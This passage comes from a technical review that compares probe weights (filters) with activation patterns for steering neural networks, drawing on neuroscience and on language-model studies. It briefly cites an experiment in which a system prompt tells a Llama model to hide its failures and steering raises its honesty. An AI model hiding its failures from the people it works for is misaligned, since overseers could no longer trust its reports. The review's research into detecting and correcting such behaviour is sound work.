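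The eight dimensions are output-null only for the cursor, since other parts of the monkey's brain still receive signals from the same neurons.

### Communication subspaces

Brain areas also read from one another selectively. A communication subspace is the set of activity patterns in one area that predict activity in another. The usual way to estimate it, according to the tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), is a linear regression with a limit on the number of patterns it may use. If the rows of X are recordings from the source area and the rows of Y are simultaneous recordings from the target area, the model is

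Y ≈ X U Vᵀ

where U has only r columns. Each column picks out one combination of source neurons, and V spreads those r signals over the target neurons. The analyst raises r until predictions on held-out data stop improving.

In *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) studied how responses in two visual areas of monkeys, V1 and V2, varied from trial to trial. V1 is the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, and V2 receives much of its input from V1. Fluctuations in V2 followed only a small set of V1 patterns, and these were not the patterns in which V1 itself fluctuated most. Ranking directions in V1 by how much activity varies along them would therefore be a poor way to find what affects V2.

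Semedo and colleagues also predicted the activity of one group of V1 neurons from another, which took more dimensions than predicting V2. Semedo (2018), in the thesis *Inter-area communication in the brain*, reports that V1 predicted V2 about as well as it predicted other V1 neurons, and that the small number of dimensions needed to predict V2 did not simply reflect low-dimensional activity there. Some dimensions of V1 activity stayed private to V1 whatever the stimulus. Interactions between V1 and V4, another visual area, were also low-dimensional in alert monkeys.

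In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026) define communication as the ability to predict activity in one area linearly from activity in another. This is weaker than the usual meaning of the word, because such a prediction could reflect a signal from V1 to V2, a signal from V2 to V1, or an input that both areas share. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) found that feedforward and feedback interactions between visual areas involve different activity patterns, which helps to separate the two directions but doesn't rule out a shared input.

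Stronger evidence comes from silencing one area while recording in the other. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, did this in mice with V1 and LM, a higher visual area. Each area reliably affected the other, but which neurons it affected changed within about a tenth of a second. The readout B between areas therefore changes over time, so a direction that matters at one moment may matter much less shortly afterwards.

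### Information that informs a choice

By recording an animal's decisions along with its neural activity, researchers can measure how much of what the neurons encode reaches behaviour. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) call this intersection information in *MINT*, a software toolbox for such analyses, and define it as the amount of stimulus information in neural activity that informs the behavioural response.

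The same neurons can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice and still have no intersection information. Suppose neuron 1 signals perfectly whether a stimulus is on the left or right, neuron 2 signals perfectly which button the animal will press, and the animal presses at random. The pair carries one bit about the stimulus and one bit about the choice, but the intersection information is zero because none of the stimulus information affects the choice.

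*Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (Panzeri, Engel and Celotto, 2026) describes a simpler estimate. The analyst decodes the stimulus on each trial and counts how often both the decoded stimulus and the animal's choice are correct. If the decoder and the animal are each right on 80% of trials, both will be right on 64% if their errors are independent, and on 80% if they fail on the same trials. A higher overlap suggests that the animal relies on the information the decoder finds.

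*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) used intersection information to study why people discount evidence against a choice they have already made. Participants saw twelve small discs, one after another, and estimated the average position of the source they came from. Halfway through, they said whether the source was to the left or right of a line. In a control condition, they instead received a cue that was correct 75% of the time. In both conditions, the next two discs had more influence on the final estimate if they agreed with the choice or cue.

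The discs could have lost influence because the brain encoded them less precisely or because later stages read them differently. Park and colleagues used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that neurons produce. In visual areas of the parietal cortex, information about a disc's position did not differ significantly between discs that agreed and those that disagreed. The Bayes factors were 0.210 after a cue and 0.359 after a choice, so the data were about 4.8 and 2.8 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Intersection information, however, was significantly lower for discs that disagreed. Across the 29 participants in this analysis, people whose estimates were more biased also tended to show a larger drop in intersection information.

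The evidence for equal encoding after a choice is weak, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They also averaged the information over separate components of the activity, so they could have missed a difference in how the components combine. Intersection information is also correlational, and a signal can track choices closely without causing them. Silencing parietal areas that carry decision signals has sometimes left animals' decisions largely intact.

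### The stimulus axis and the choice axis

Park and colleagues explain their result with two directions in activity space. Along the stimulus axis, activity changes with what the person sees, and along the choice axis it changes with what the person will report. If the angle between the axes is θ, a change of length α along the stimulus axis moves activity by α cos θ along the choice axis. At 30 degrees, 87% of the change carries over, but at 80 degrees only 17% does. The same stimulus information can therefore have a large or small effect on behaviour, depending on the angle. Park and colleagues propose that the axes were less well aligned for discs that contradicted the earlier choice or cue.

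Panzeri and colleagues cite three animal studies in which the axes that best decoded the animal's choice differed from those that best decoded the stimulus. They also cite work in which a decoder using an animal's neural activity distinguished stimuli better than the animal did in its behaviour. Both results imply that behaviour doesn't always rely on the best available readout. But noise in the recordings also affects which axis a decoder finds, so a difference between two fitted axes doesn't by itself prove that the brain reads along a different direction.

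Training can also bring the axes together. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) recorded 15,406 neural units in 51 brain regions while mice watched a moving pattern and licked a spout when it sped up. Small changes in the pattern's speed affected neurons in most regions, including many outside the visual system, but not in the nuclei that control the mouth and face. In regions that accumulated evidence over time, the same activity patterns encoded the visual evidence and the preparation to lick, while different patterns accompanied the lick itself. Steering along a stimulus direction might therefore work better in those regions than in an early visual area, although the study didn't test this.

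### What decoders and encoders show about causes

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions encoding and decoding models support. An encoding model predicts activity from a variable, and a feature of the activity is relevant to encoding if it changes with that variable. A decoding model predicts the variable from activity, and a feature is relevant to decoding if leaving it out makes the best possible decoder worse. The conclusions also depend on whether the variable is a stimulus, which comes before the activity, or a response, which comes after it.

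| Result for a feature | If the variable is a stimulus | If the variable is a response |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to encoding | The stimulus affects it | It may cause the response, or share a cause with it |
| Irrelevant to encoding | The stimulus doesn't affect it | It doesn't cause the response |
| Relevant to decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Irrelevant to decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
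| Relevant to encoding, irrelevant to decoding | The stimulus affects it only indirectly | It isn't a direct cause |
| Irrelevant to encoding, relevant to decoding | Not an effect, but helps the decoder | Not a cause, but helps the decoder |

A decoder alone therefore can't settle a causal question. One of their counterexamples, with a few numbers added, shows how steering can fail completely. An unrecorded signal H is either +1 or −1 and determines the response, so R = H. The experimenter records two features, X₁ and X₂. X₂ is noise unrelated to H, and X₁ = H + X₂. A decoder can recover the response perfectly by computing X₁ − X₂.

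On one trial, H = −1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = 2. The decoder correctly gives 2 − 3 = −1. The experimenter then steers along the decoder's weights by adding 1 to X₁ and subtracting 1 from X₂. The decoder now gives 3 − 2 = +1, but the response is still −1 because neither feature affects it. The same could happen in a language model if a probe decodes a variable at one token while the output depends on an earlier copy at another token.

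Decoding can also miss causes. If X₂ affects the response only through X₁, then X₂ adds nothing once the decoder has X₁, so it is irrelevant to decoding even though changing it would change the response. Weichwald and colleagues point out that these rules extend an earlier result by Haufe and colleagues to nonlinear decoders. Haufe and colleagues had shown that a feature can have a large weight in a linear decoder without carrying the signal.

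The rules also apply to probes in artificial networks. Whether a sentence is true is a property of the input, so truth acts as a stimulus. A difference of means is then an encoding model, and if the analyst varies truth independently of everything else, a nonzero difference shows that truth affects the activations. A nonzero probe weight doesn't show that truth affects the individual feature it is assigned to. Whether the network's answer will be wrong is a property of the output, and for such a variable neither a probe nor a difference of means can show that the activations cause the answer.

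The rules also assume that causal effects never cancel exactly. If a feature promotes a response by one route and suppresses it equally by another, the feature and the response will look unrelated. Networks that compensate for disturbances could come close to violating this assumption.

### Where artificial networks differ

Much of this carries over to artificial networks, whose components also read through linear maps that can have large null spaces. An attention head in a transformer, for example, might map a 4,096-dimensional residual stream to 128 numbers, which leaves at least 3,968 dimensions output-null for that map. The "disconnected" directions that Makelov and colleagues described are output-null in the same sense. Pal and colleagues note that researchers have found communication subspaces in artificial networks too.

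The largest difference is that an analyst can inspect an artificial network's readout using all its weights, so Lebedev's objection about regression doesn't apply. The analyst can also differentiate the output with respect to an activation h to get a matrix J of sensitivities. A small push of size α along v changes the output by approximately αJv. The analyst can therefore check whether a probe's direction is output-null without guessing at B, although J changes with the input and the approximation can fail for large pushes.

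Artificial networks also allow far more precise interventions than brains do. Hennig and colleagues recorded fewer than 100 units from a motor cortex with millions of neurons. Panzeri and colleagues say that most of the evidence they review on spike timing is observational, partly because stimulating tissue without single-cell precision changes the information unpredictably. In an artificial network, an analyst can change any number in an activation by an exact amount, rerun the same input and compare the outputs.

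But the null space of a whole transformer is harder to describe than that of a muscle readout. A direction that has no effect on one layer stays in the residual stream, where any later layer can read it. The final map to the vocabulary often produces more than 100,000 scores from a few thousand numbers, so it need not have a null space. Counting dimensions therefore can't explain a steering failure in a language model the way it can for an arm with thirty muscles. However, a null result at the model's final output already includes the later layers' response to the intervention. That makes it stronger evidence than a null result at the muscles during preparation, when the neural activity may still affect the movement a moment later.

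Hennig and colleagues tested their hypotheses only within the patterns that the monkeys' neurons naturally produce, because earlier experiments had found that neural activity can't readily leave them. A steering vector can push a network's activity in any direction, including outside the patterns the network naturally produces, so the network's response may have little to do with how it ordinarily uses the variable.

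## The direction that reads a variable and the direction that writes it

A probe's weight vector, called the filter, is the best direction for reading a variable from the activations. Steering requires the pattern, which is the direction in which the activations move when the variable changes. The two usually differ, so an analyst who steers with a probe's weights may see no effect on a variable even though the network uses it.

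### Where the filter comes from

Suppose that a variable s moves the activations along a pattern p, and that everything else the network computes adds a remainder n:

h = s p + n

Raising s by one moves h by p. If n is unrelated to s, the difference in mean h between inputs with s = 1 and s = 0 is also p, because the average of n is the same in both groups and cancels.

A least-squares probe chooses w so that w·h comes as close as possible to s on average. With h and s centred at zero, the best weights satisfy Σw = Cov(h, s), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Since n is unrelated to s, Cov(h, s) equals Var(s) p, which gives

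w = Var(s) Σ⁻¹p ∝ Σ⁻¹p

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the weights along directions where the activations vary a lot and enlarges them where the activations vary little. The filter and the pattern are parallel only if p is an eigenvector of Σ, as it is when the activations vary equally in all directions.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A good filter amplifies the signal and suppresses everything else, and suppression can require large weights on sensors with no signal. Researchers often took a large classifier weight as a sign that the signal was present at that sensor. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who could remove the wrong tissue by using classifier weights to decide where to cut.

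### A two-number example

The simplest case in Haufe and colleagues has two measurements. One contains the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other contains only the disturbance:

h₁ = s + n, h₂ = n

The pattern is (1, 0), because changing s moves only h₁. The filter is (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ = s. If s has variance 1 and n has variance 4, then Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and the formula Σ⁻¹p also gives (1, −1).

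If the network computes an output from these two numbers with a linear readout r, a unit step along a direction v changes the output by r·v. The unit vector along the filter is (0.71, −0.71).

| Readout r | What the network outputs | Unit step along the pattern | Unit step along the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | s + 2n | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | s | +1 | +1.41 |
| (1, 0) | s + n | +1 | +0.71 |
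| (0, 1) | n | 0 | −0.71 |

With the readout (1, 1), the probe decodes s perfectly and the network uses s, but steering along the filter doesn't change the output at any strength. The filter is an output-null direction for this readout, like the difference between the two neurons in the muscle example.

When the network's readout weights are (1, −1), the filter steers better than the pattern. These weights cancel the disturbance exactly as the probe does, so the filter points along the readout, and no other direction raises a linear output more per unit of length. A step of (0.5, −0.5) raises both the probe's reading and the output by 1, just as a real increase of 1 in s would, and it is shorter than the pattern. Training a network to report s would favor this readout, so steering with probe weights is not always a mistake.

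The last row is the most misleading case. The network does not use s, but a step along the filter still changes the output because the step also moves h₂. An analyst who steered only with the filter would conclude that the network uses s with the sign reversed.

In a linear network, r·p is the effect of the variable s on the output in normal operation, so steering along the pattern p tests whether the network uses s at that layer. Steering along the filter instead tests whether the network's readout r overlaps with the probe's weights.

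### Recovering the pattern from a probe

An analyst who has already fitted a probe can convert its filter into a pattern. For a single variable, the formula from Haufe and colleagues is

a = Σw / Var(w·h)

In the example, Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), and w·h has variance 1, so a = (1, 0), which is the true pattern. For a least-squares probe, a is proportional to Cov(h, s). If s is a yes-or-no variable, this covariance points along the difference between the two class means, so the analyst can find the same direction by subtracting the means, without training a probe.

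Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 sensors. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distracting source 60% and noise 30%. Over 100 simulated datasets, the recovered patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, while the filter of an unregularised classifier correlated with it at only 0.44. The filters also varied more between datasets, because each dataset had different noise to suppress.

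*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out a limitation of the conversion, which is that the pattern does not show what the probe uses. Because Σw is the covariance between the activations and the probe's predictions, the pattern depends on the weights only through those predictions. Two probes with very different weights but the same predictions therefore have the same pattern, and a probe that gives part of a brain image zero weight can still have large pattern values there. This hardly matters for steering, because the analyst wants to know how the activations change with the variable.

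The pattern also includes the effects of anything correlated with the variable, which is a more serious problem for steering. Suppose true statements in a dataset are on average half a unit more formal, and formality moves the activations along q. The difference of means is then p + 0.5q, and adding it makes the activations both "truer" and more formal. Haufe and colleagues say that neither patterns nor filters can separate processes that occur together. The remedy is better data, such as pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable of interest.

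### Probes that follow the quietest directions

The pull of Σ⁻¹ towards directions with little variation can ruin a probe for steering even when the useful signal is strong. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out how. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The least-squares problem then splits into a separate problem for each component, and the weight on each one is

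weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. λ is zero in ordinary least squares and positive in ridge regression.

In a finite sample of size n, even a component unrelated to the target won't have exactly zero covariance with it. If σ is the standard deviation along the component and the target has standard deviation 1, the covariance will typically be about σ/√n. Dividing by the variance, σ², gives a weight of about 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a penalty λ, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero as σ shrinks.

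The numbers below are invented, except for n and λ, which match those Emneby and colleagues used for a language model. The useful component has a correlation of 0.5 with the target.

| | Useful component | Irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with target | 1 | 0.00011 |
| Weight with no penalty | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Typical contribution to the reading | 0.5 | 0.011 |
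| Weight with λ = 10,000 and n = 8,000 | 0.19 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the irrelevant component has more than four times the weight of the useful one, but it hardly affects the reading because the probe multiplies that weight by a very small activation. Steering skips this multiplication, so a push along the weight vector puts 95% of its squared length into the irrelevant component. The same vector can therefore read the variable well but work poorly for steering. A real activation space may have thousands of irrelevant components.

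### The two tests in *Pretty Linear Liars*

Emneby and colleagues tested this account in two networks. One was a four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained to predict sequences from a small random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and an analyst can calculate these probabilities and the correct prediction exactly. The probes predicted the three probabilities from the activations for every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues then steered towards chosen probabilities and measured how far the network's predictions were from the correct ones.

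The other network was Llama-2-7B, a language model. The variable was the birth year of 8,000 named people born between 1900 and 1999. The activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, came from layer 8 at the last token of the name. Earlier work had shown that directions in this model can control such numeric facts, so a failure would suggest a problem with the probe. Emneby and colleagues gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19" and computed the average decade implied by its probabilities for the next digit. They then did an interchange along the tested direction, replacing one person's value with a second person's, and measured the squared distance between the model's new answer and the second person's decade.

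Each test compared directions from an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe, and distributed alignment search, which trains a direction directly on the outcome of interchanges. In the small transformer, each method gave a plane instead of a single direction.

| Network | Direction | Probe error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
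| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Trained on effect | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on effect | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe with the lowest reading error was useless for intervention. In Llama-2-7B, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, which corresponds to a typical miss of 3.7 decades. The ridge probe reduced the typical miss to 2.7 decades, and the trained direction reduced it to 2.5. Although the ridge probe was fitted only to read the birth year, it was much closer to the trained direction than the least-squares probe was.

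Testing the probes on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama but not in the small transformer. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the Llama data, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's held-out error was 0.28. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe read held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe but still failed to steer. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of that probe's squared weight. Variation that small could be rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, although they leave its source open.

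The comparison somewhat favours ridge regression, because they chose the penalty that gave the lowest intervention error. That choice uses some causal information, but only to pick one probe from about a dozen, all fitted for decoding. They also report that ridge regression wasn't simply finding the direction of greatest variation. In Llama-2-7B, the largest principal component had a variance of 25,570, but the ridge probe gave it little weight.

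The mathematics explains why unregularised probes go wrong, but doesn't prove that ridge probes find directions the network uses. The evidence from language models comes from one model and one variable, and even the best direction left about half of the original error. The theory covers only regression on continuous variables, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers.

### A wrong direction or a short step?

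These results don't fully establish that the least-squares direction was wrong, because the interventions along it were also tiny. An interchange moves the activation only as far as two real inputs differ along the direction. In Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation is 0.14 along the least-squares direction, 1.96 along the ridge direction and 2.88 along the trained direction. The typical least-squares step was therefore about 14 times shorter than the ridge step and 20 times shorter than the trained one.

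A rough calculation suggests that both problems mattered. If the output depended only on the component along the trained direction, a step at 84.7° to it would have 9% of the effect of an equally long step along it. Making the step 20 times shorter as well would leave about 0.5%. (An angle of 84.7° is still closer than chance. In 4,096 dimensions, most random directions are within two degrees of perpendicular, so the least-squares direction does contain a little of the useful one.)

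Emneby and colleagues also searched for an effective direction among the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights and found none. But that search also used interchange, so its steps were small for the same reason. They don't report steering along the different directions with pushes of equal length, a comparison that would distinguish between the two explanations.

A short step, matching the normal variation in activations along a direction, is appropriate for testing whether a network uses a variable through that direction. If activations barely vary along the direction in ordinary operation, it probably has little effect on the network's ordinary behavior. Testing whether the direction could steer the network requires a larger step.

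The formula for changing a probe's reading by c has the same weakness, because the vector it adds has length c/‖w‖. If the probe has huge weights on low-variance components, the formula moves the activations very little. In the robot experiment of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the jump of one fifth of the task doesn't show how far the activations moved, because that distance depended on the size of the probe's weights.

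To test why steering along a probe's weights (the filter) failed, the analyst can compute the pattern, either the difference of means or Σw, from the activations already stored for fitting the probe, and then steer along both directions at the same several lengths. If the pattern works and the filter doesn't, the filter was the wrong direction. If the filter works at larger lengths, the original step was too short. If neither works, the cause is probably something else, such as a variable the network doesn't use at that layer.

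### How a penalty turns the filter towards the pattern

Haufe and colleagues concluded that regularisation doesn't make a filter interpretable, while Emneby and colleagues recommend it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. For all the components together, the ridge solution is

w = (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹ Cov(h, s)

With λ = 0 this is the filter. As λ grows, the identity matrix I swamps Σ, and w turns towards Cov(h, s), which is the pattern. In the two-number example, the ridge weights are proportional to (4 + λ/n, −4):

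| λ/n | Angle to the pattern | Effect of a unit step when the readout is (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 0 |
| 4 | 27° | 0.45 |
| 36 | 6° | 0.90 |

Haufe and colleagues' simulation fits this account. A penalty on squared weights raised the correlation between filter and true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, while a penalty that favours weights of exactly zero raised it to 0.65. Converting the filter instead gave a much higher correlation, at least 0.96. Analysts usually choose the penalty for predictive accuracy, so they generally stop increasing it long before w reaches the pattern. Haufe and colleagues are therefore right that regularisation does not turn a filter into a pattern, though it makes the filter better for steering.

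In Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found that the intervention error fell at first and then rose again as λ increased, even though a larger penalty turns the direction further towards the pattern. One likely reason is that the pattern is estimated from covariance, which favours components with large variation. The largest principal component has a standard deviation of 160, so a correlation of just 0.01 with birth year gives a covariance of 1.6, and with 8,000 examples a correlation that size arises by chance. A component like the ridge direction, with a standard deviation of 1.96 and a correlation of 0.5, has a covariance of only 0.98. The estimated pattern could therefore point mostly along a large, irrelevant component. Haufe and colleagues warn of the same problem in brain recordings, where a large artefact with a slight correlation can dominate the pattern.

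The test itself may be another reason. Interchange uses the same direction to read the difference between two inputs and to write it, so the direction has to be good for both. In the two-number example, interchange along the pattern copies h₁ = s + n from the other input, disturbance included. Interchange along the filter reads s correctly but writes it along the wrong direction. The best single direction will often be a compromise. An analyst can avoid the compromise by reading with the filter and writing with the pattern, scaled so that w·p = 1:

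h + (w·h_source − w·h)p

In the example, this replaces s with the other input's value and leaves n unchanged, which no interchange along a single direction can do.

### Difference of means against classifier weights

Language model researchers noticed early that these directions differ. Li and colleagues (2023) introduced inference-time intervention. The classifier-based version steers along a probe's weight vector and scales the shift by the standard deviation of the activations in that direction. In the same year, Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions for truth had a larger causal effect on a model's outputs than directions from other probes.

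Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the difference of means with classifier weights as steering directions. They tested seven behaviours, such as refusing a request, at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one showing the behaviour and one not. In multiple-choice tests, the difference of means gave the target answer an average probability of 71%, compared with 56% for the classifier weights. It did better on all seven behaviours, although both directions clearly separated the two kinds of response in the example the paper plots.

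Im and Li also prove that the difference of means is the optimal steering vector. They define the optimal v as the one that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two responses in a pair. The mean always minimises squared error, so the theorem is correct, but it concerns how closely the steered activations match the target activations, not how steering changes the output. The readout (1, −1) above shows that a shorter vector can sometimes have the same effect on the output.

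The classifier vector may also have performed poorly in their experiment partly because the steps along it were too small. They multiplied each vector by at most 3, and in their illustration the classifier vector was much shorter than the ideal shift.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives all its steering vectors the same length, so differences in length can't explain its results. It compares the difference of means with linear discriminant analysis, a classifier whose weights are a filter: the difference of means multiplied by Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the within-class covariance of the activations. The difference of means steered better overall across two models. The paper suggests that this is because Σ is too hard to estimate in such a large space. That is plausible, but the filter could steer worse even with a perfect estimate. In *AxBench*,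 the difference of means also steered better than the probe.

The two directions can also nearly coincide. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared logistic-regression weights with the difference of means for compassion and honesty. The average cosine similarity across layers, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model, 0.98 for compassion in a Qwen model, and 0.94 for honesty in the Llama model. Steering with the logistic-regression direction worked well, raising the Llama model's honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100 under a system prompt that told it to hide its failures.

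*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights and patterns of 150 probes covering 25 tasks in two language models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, or angles above 70 degrees. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. Patterns were also more stable than weights. When the researchers refitted each probe on five overlapping parts of the data, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of about 0.83, compared with 0.99 for patterns. For this reason, the paper builds its directions from the means.

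How the probes were fitted could explain some of the contrast. Im and Li note that when a classifier starts from zero weights, the first training step points its weights close to the difference of means, and later steps can turn them away. A strong penalty or an early stop therefore keeps the weights near the pattern. Herbster and colleagues used a penalty and only 50 training scenarios for each trait, too few to learn much about how activations covary in thousands of dimensions. The chain-of-thought probes were fitted to rescaled activations. Converting their weights back required dividing each one by the standard deviation of its dimension, which enlarges the weights on dimensions where activations vary little.

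How well the classes separate matters too. In Herbster and colleagues' Qwen model, honest and dishonest activations overlapped more, and the average cosine fell to 0.80. They suggest that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it finds the more discriminating direction. That is a good reason to use it to decide when to intervene, which is part of their method, but the direction it finds isn't necessarily the better one to add.

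### Measuring and intervening at the output

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) draw a similar distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, but derive it from the model's output layer instead of the statistics of its activations. They distinguish a concept's measurement direction, which a linear probe can use to read the concept, from its intervention direction, which changes the concept when added to the activation.

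In the last layer, the logit of each word is the dot product of the activation with a vector for that word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore the dot product of the activation with the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", so this difference is a measurement direction for gender. Adding it to the activation would make "queen" more likely relative to "king", but might also change unrelated choices, such as whether the word has a capital letter.

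Suppose that in two dimensions, (1, 0) measures gender and (1, 1) measures capitalisation. Adding (1, 0) raises the log-odds for both gender and capitalisation by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds for gender by 1 and leaves capitalisation unchanged, so (1, −1) is the direction for intervening on gender.

To find such directions, Park, Choe and Veitch replace the ordinary dot product with what they call a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate it as

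⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where γ stands for the word vectors across the vocabulary. Multiplying a measurement direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns it into an intervention direction. In the toy example, if the word vectors vary independently and equally along (1, 0) and (1, 1), this gives exactly (1, −1). Haufe and colleagues' conversion uses a different matrix, the covariance of the activations, because it answers a different question. Their pattern is the direction in which activations move when a variable changes, whereas the intervention direction here is chosen to change one output and leave others alone.

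The model's behaviour doesn't determine which inner product is right. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that transforming the word vectors with any invertible matrix A, and the activations with the inverse of its transpose, leaves every output probability the same. Such a transformation can change the angle between two measurement directions, or between a filter and a pattern, but not the product w·p. Cosines like those above therefore depend on the coordinates the model happens to use. They still matter in practice, because the effect of adding a filter to an activation depends on those coordinates too.

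Park, Choe and Veitch supported their choice of inner product with experiments on Llama-2, in which unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this happens almost everywhere, even where the theory predicts it shouldn't. If so, the result is weak evidence for their inner product, which could still produce useful steering vectors.

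The same three researchers, joined by Todd Nief, later criticised the original method themselves. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, note that keeping a difference between two logits constant doesn't keep the probabilities constant, because every other word's logit affects them as well. They call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch", since the weights are a rule for measuring activations and not a change in activations. Their alternative, dual steering, takes small steps Δh that satisfy

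Cov(γ | h) Δh = ε w

Here ε sets the step size, and the covariance weights each word by its current probability. The direction therefore depends on the input and changes as steering proceeds. Under their assumptions, steering this way reaches a chosen probe reading with the smallest possible change to the model's output distribution.

In tests on the language model Gemma-3-4B, dual steering and ordinary steering both made the target concept more likely, but their side effects differed. When the target was third-person verbs and the sentence ended "to build and", ordinary steering gave a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary steering with a difference of means often avoided this leakage too, although it could still change how the unrelated words ranked.

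These experiments can't explain why a probe direction would have no effect at all. The theory assumes that the probe's reading determines the concept's probability for every possible activation, so raising the reading has to change the output. That assumption fails in the two-number example with readout (1, 1). Park, Nief and colleagues also worked only with the representations that feed directly into the output probabilities, whereas most steering happens in earlier layers, where the readout includes all the computation that follows.

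## Decoded variables that the network does not use

Steering can change the output only through variables that the network uses to compute it. If a probe decodes a variable that the network does not use, steering along the probe's filter or pattern will not change the output at any strength.

A variable can be easy to decode and still give no control over a network's behaviour, for at least three reasons. It may predict the behaviour without contributing to it. It may summarise many separate causes, as "this answer will be wrong" does, so that no single direction controls it. Or its direction may overlap with one that the task needs, so that any push strong enough to change the variable also damages the computation. In that last case, the network does use the direction, but perhaps not for the variable the analyst decoded.

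### Correlates of the label

Models get harder questions wrong more often, so a probe for "this answer will be wrong" can score well by detecting how hard the question is. The difference between the mean activations for wrong and right answers also reflects difficulty, and subtracting that difference from the activations doesn't make the question easier.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a probe on the activations of Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before any answer appeared, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities that the model gave its own tokens predicted this with an AUROC of only 0.515. But on 1,164 further questions, those probabilities combined with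 simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so its score reflected more than difficulty. But a text classifier fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of the signal is in the wording.

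Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a stronger signal. A linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, was correct. The AUROC was already 0.79 after the first reasoning step. When asked, the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for correct ones. Four attempts to use the probe's signal failed: steering, picking the best of several answers with the probe, having the model correct itself, and replacing activations. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how well the computation is going but does not cause it.

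Replacing activations made the output incoherent, so that result is weak evidence about the signal's role. The failure to pick the best answer is the most interesting of the four, because picking only requires the probe to rank answers to the same question, and the signal doesn't have to cause anything. A probe that mostly separates hard questions from easy ones would fail in this way. Some correctness probes can rank answers to the same question. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, using a probe to pick the best of ten answers to medical questions raised accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 7.4 points for a majority vote.

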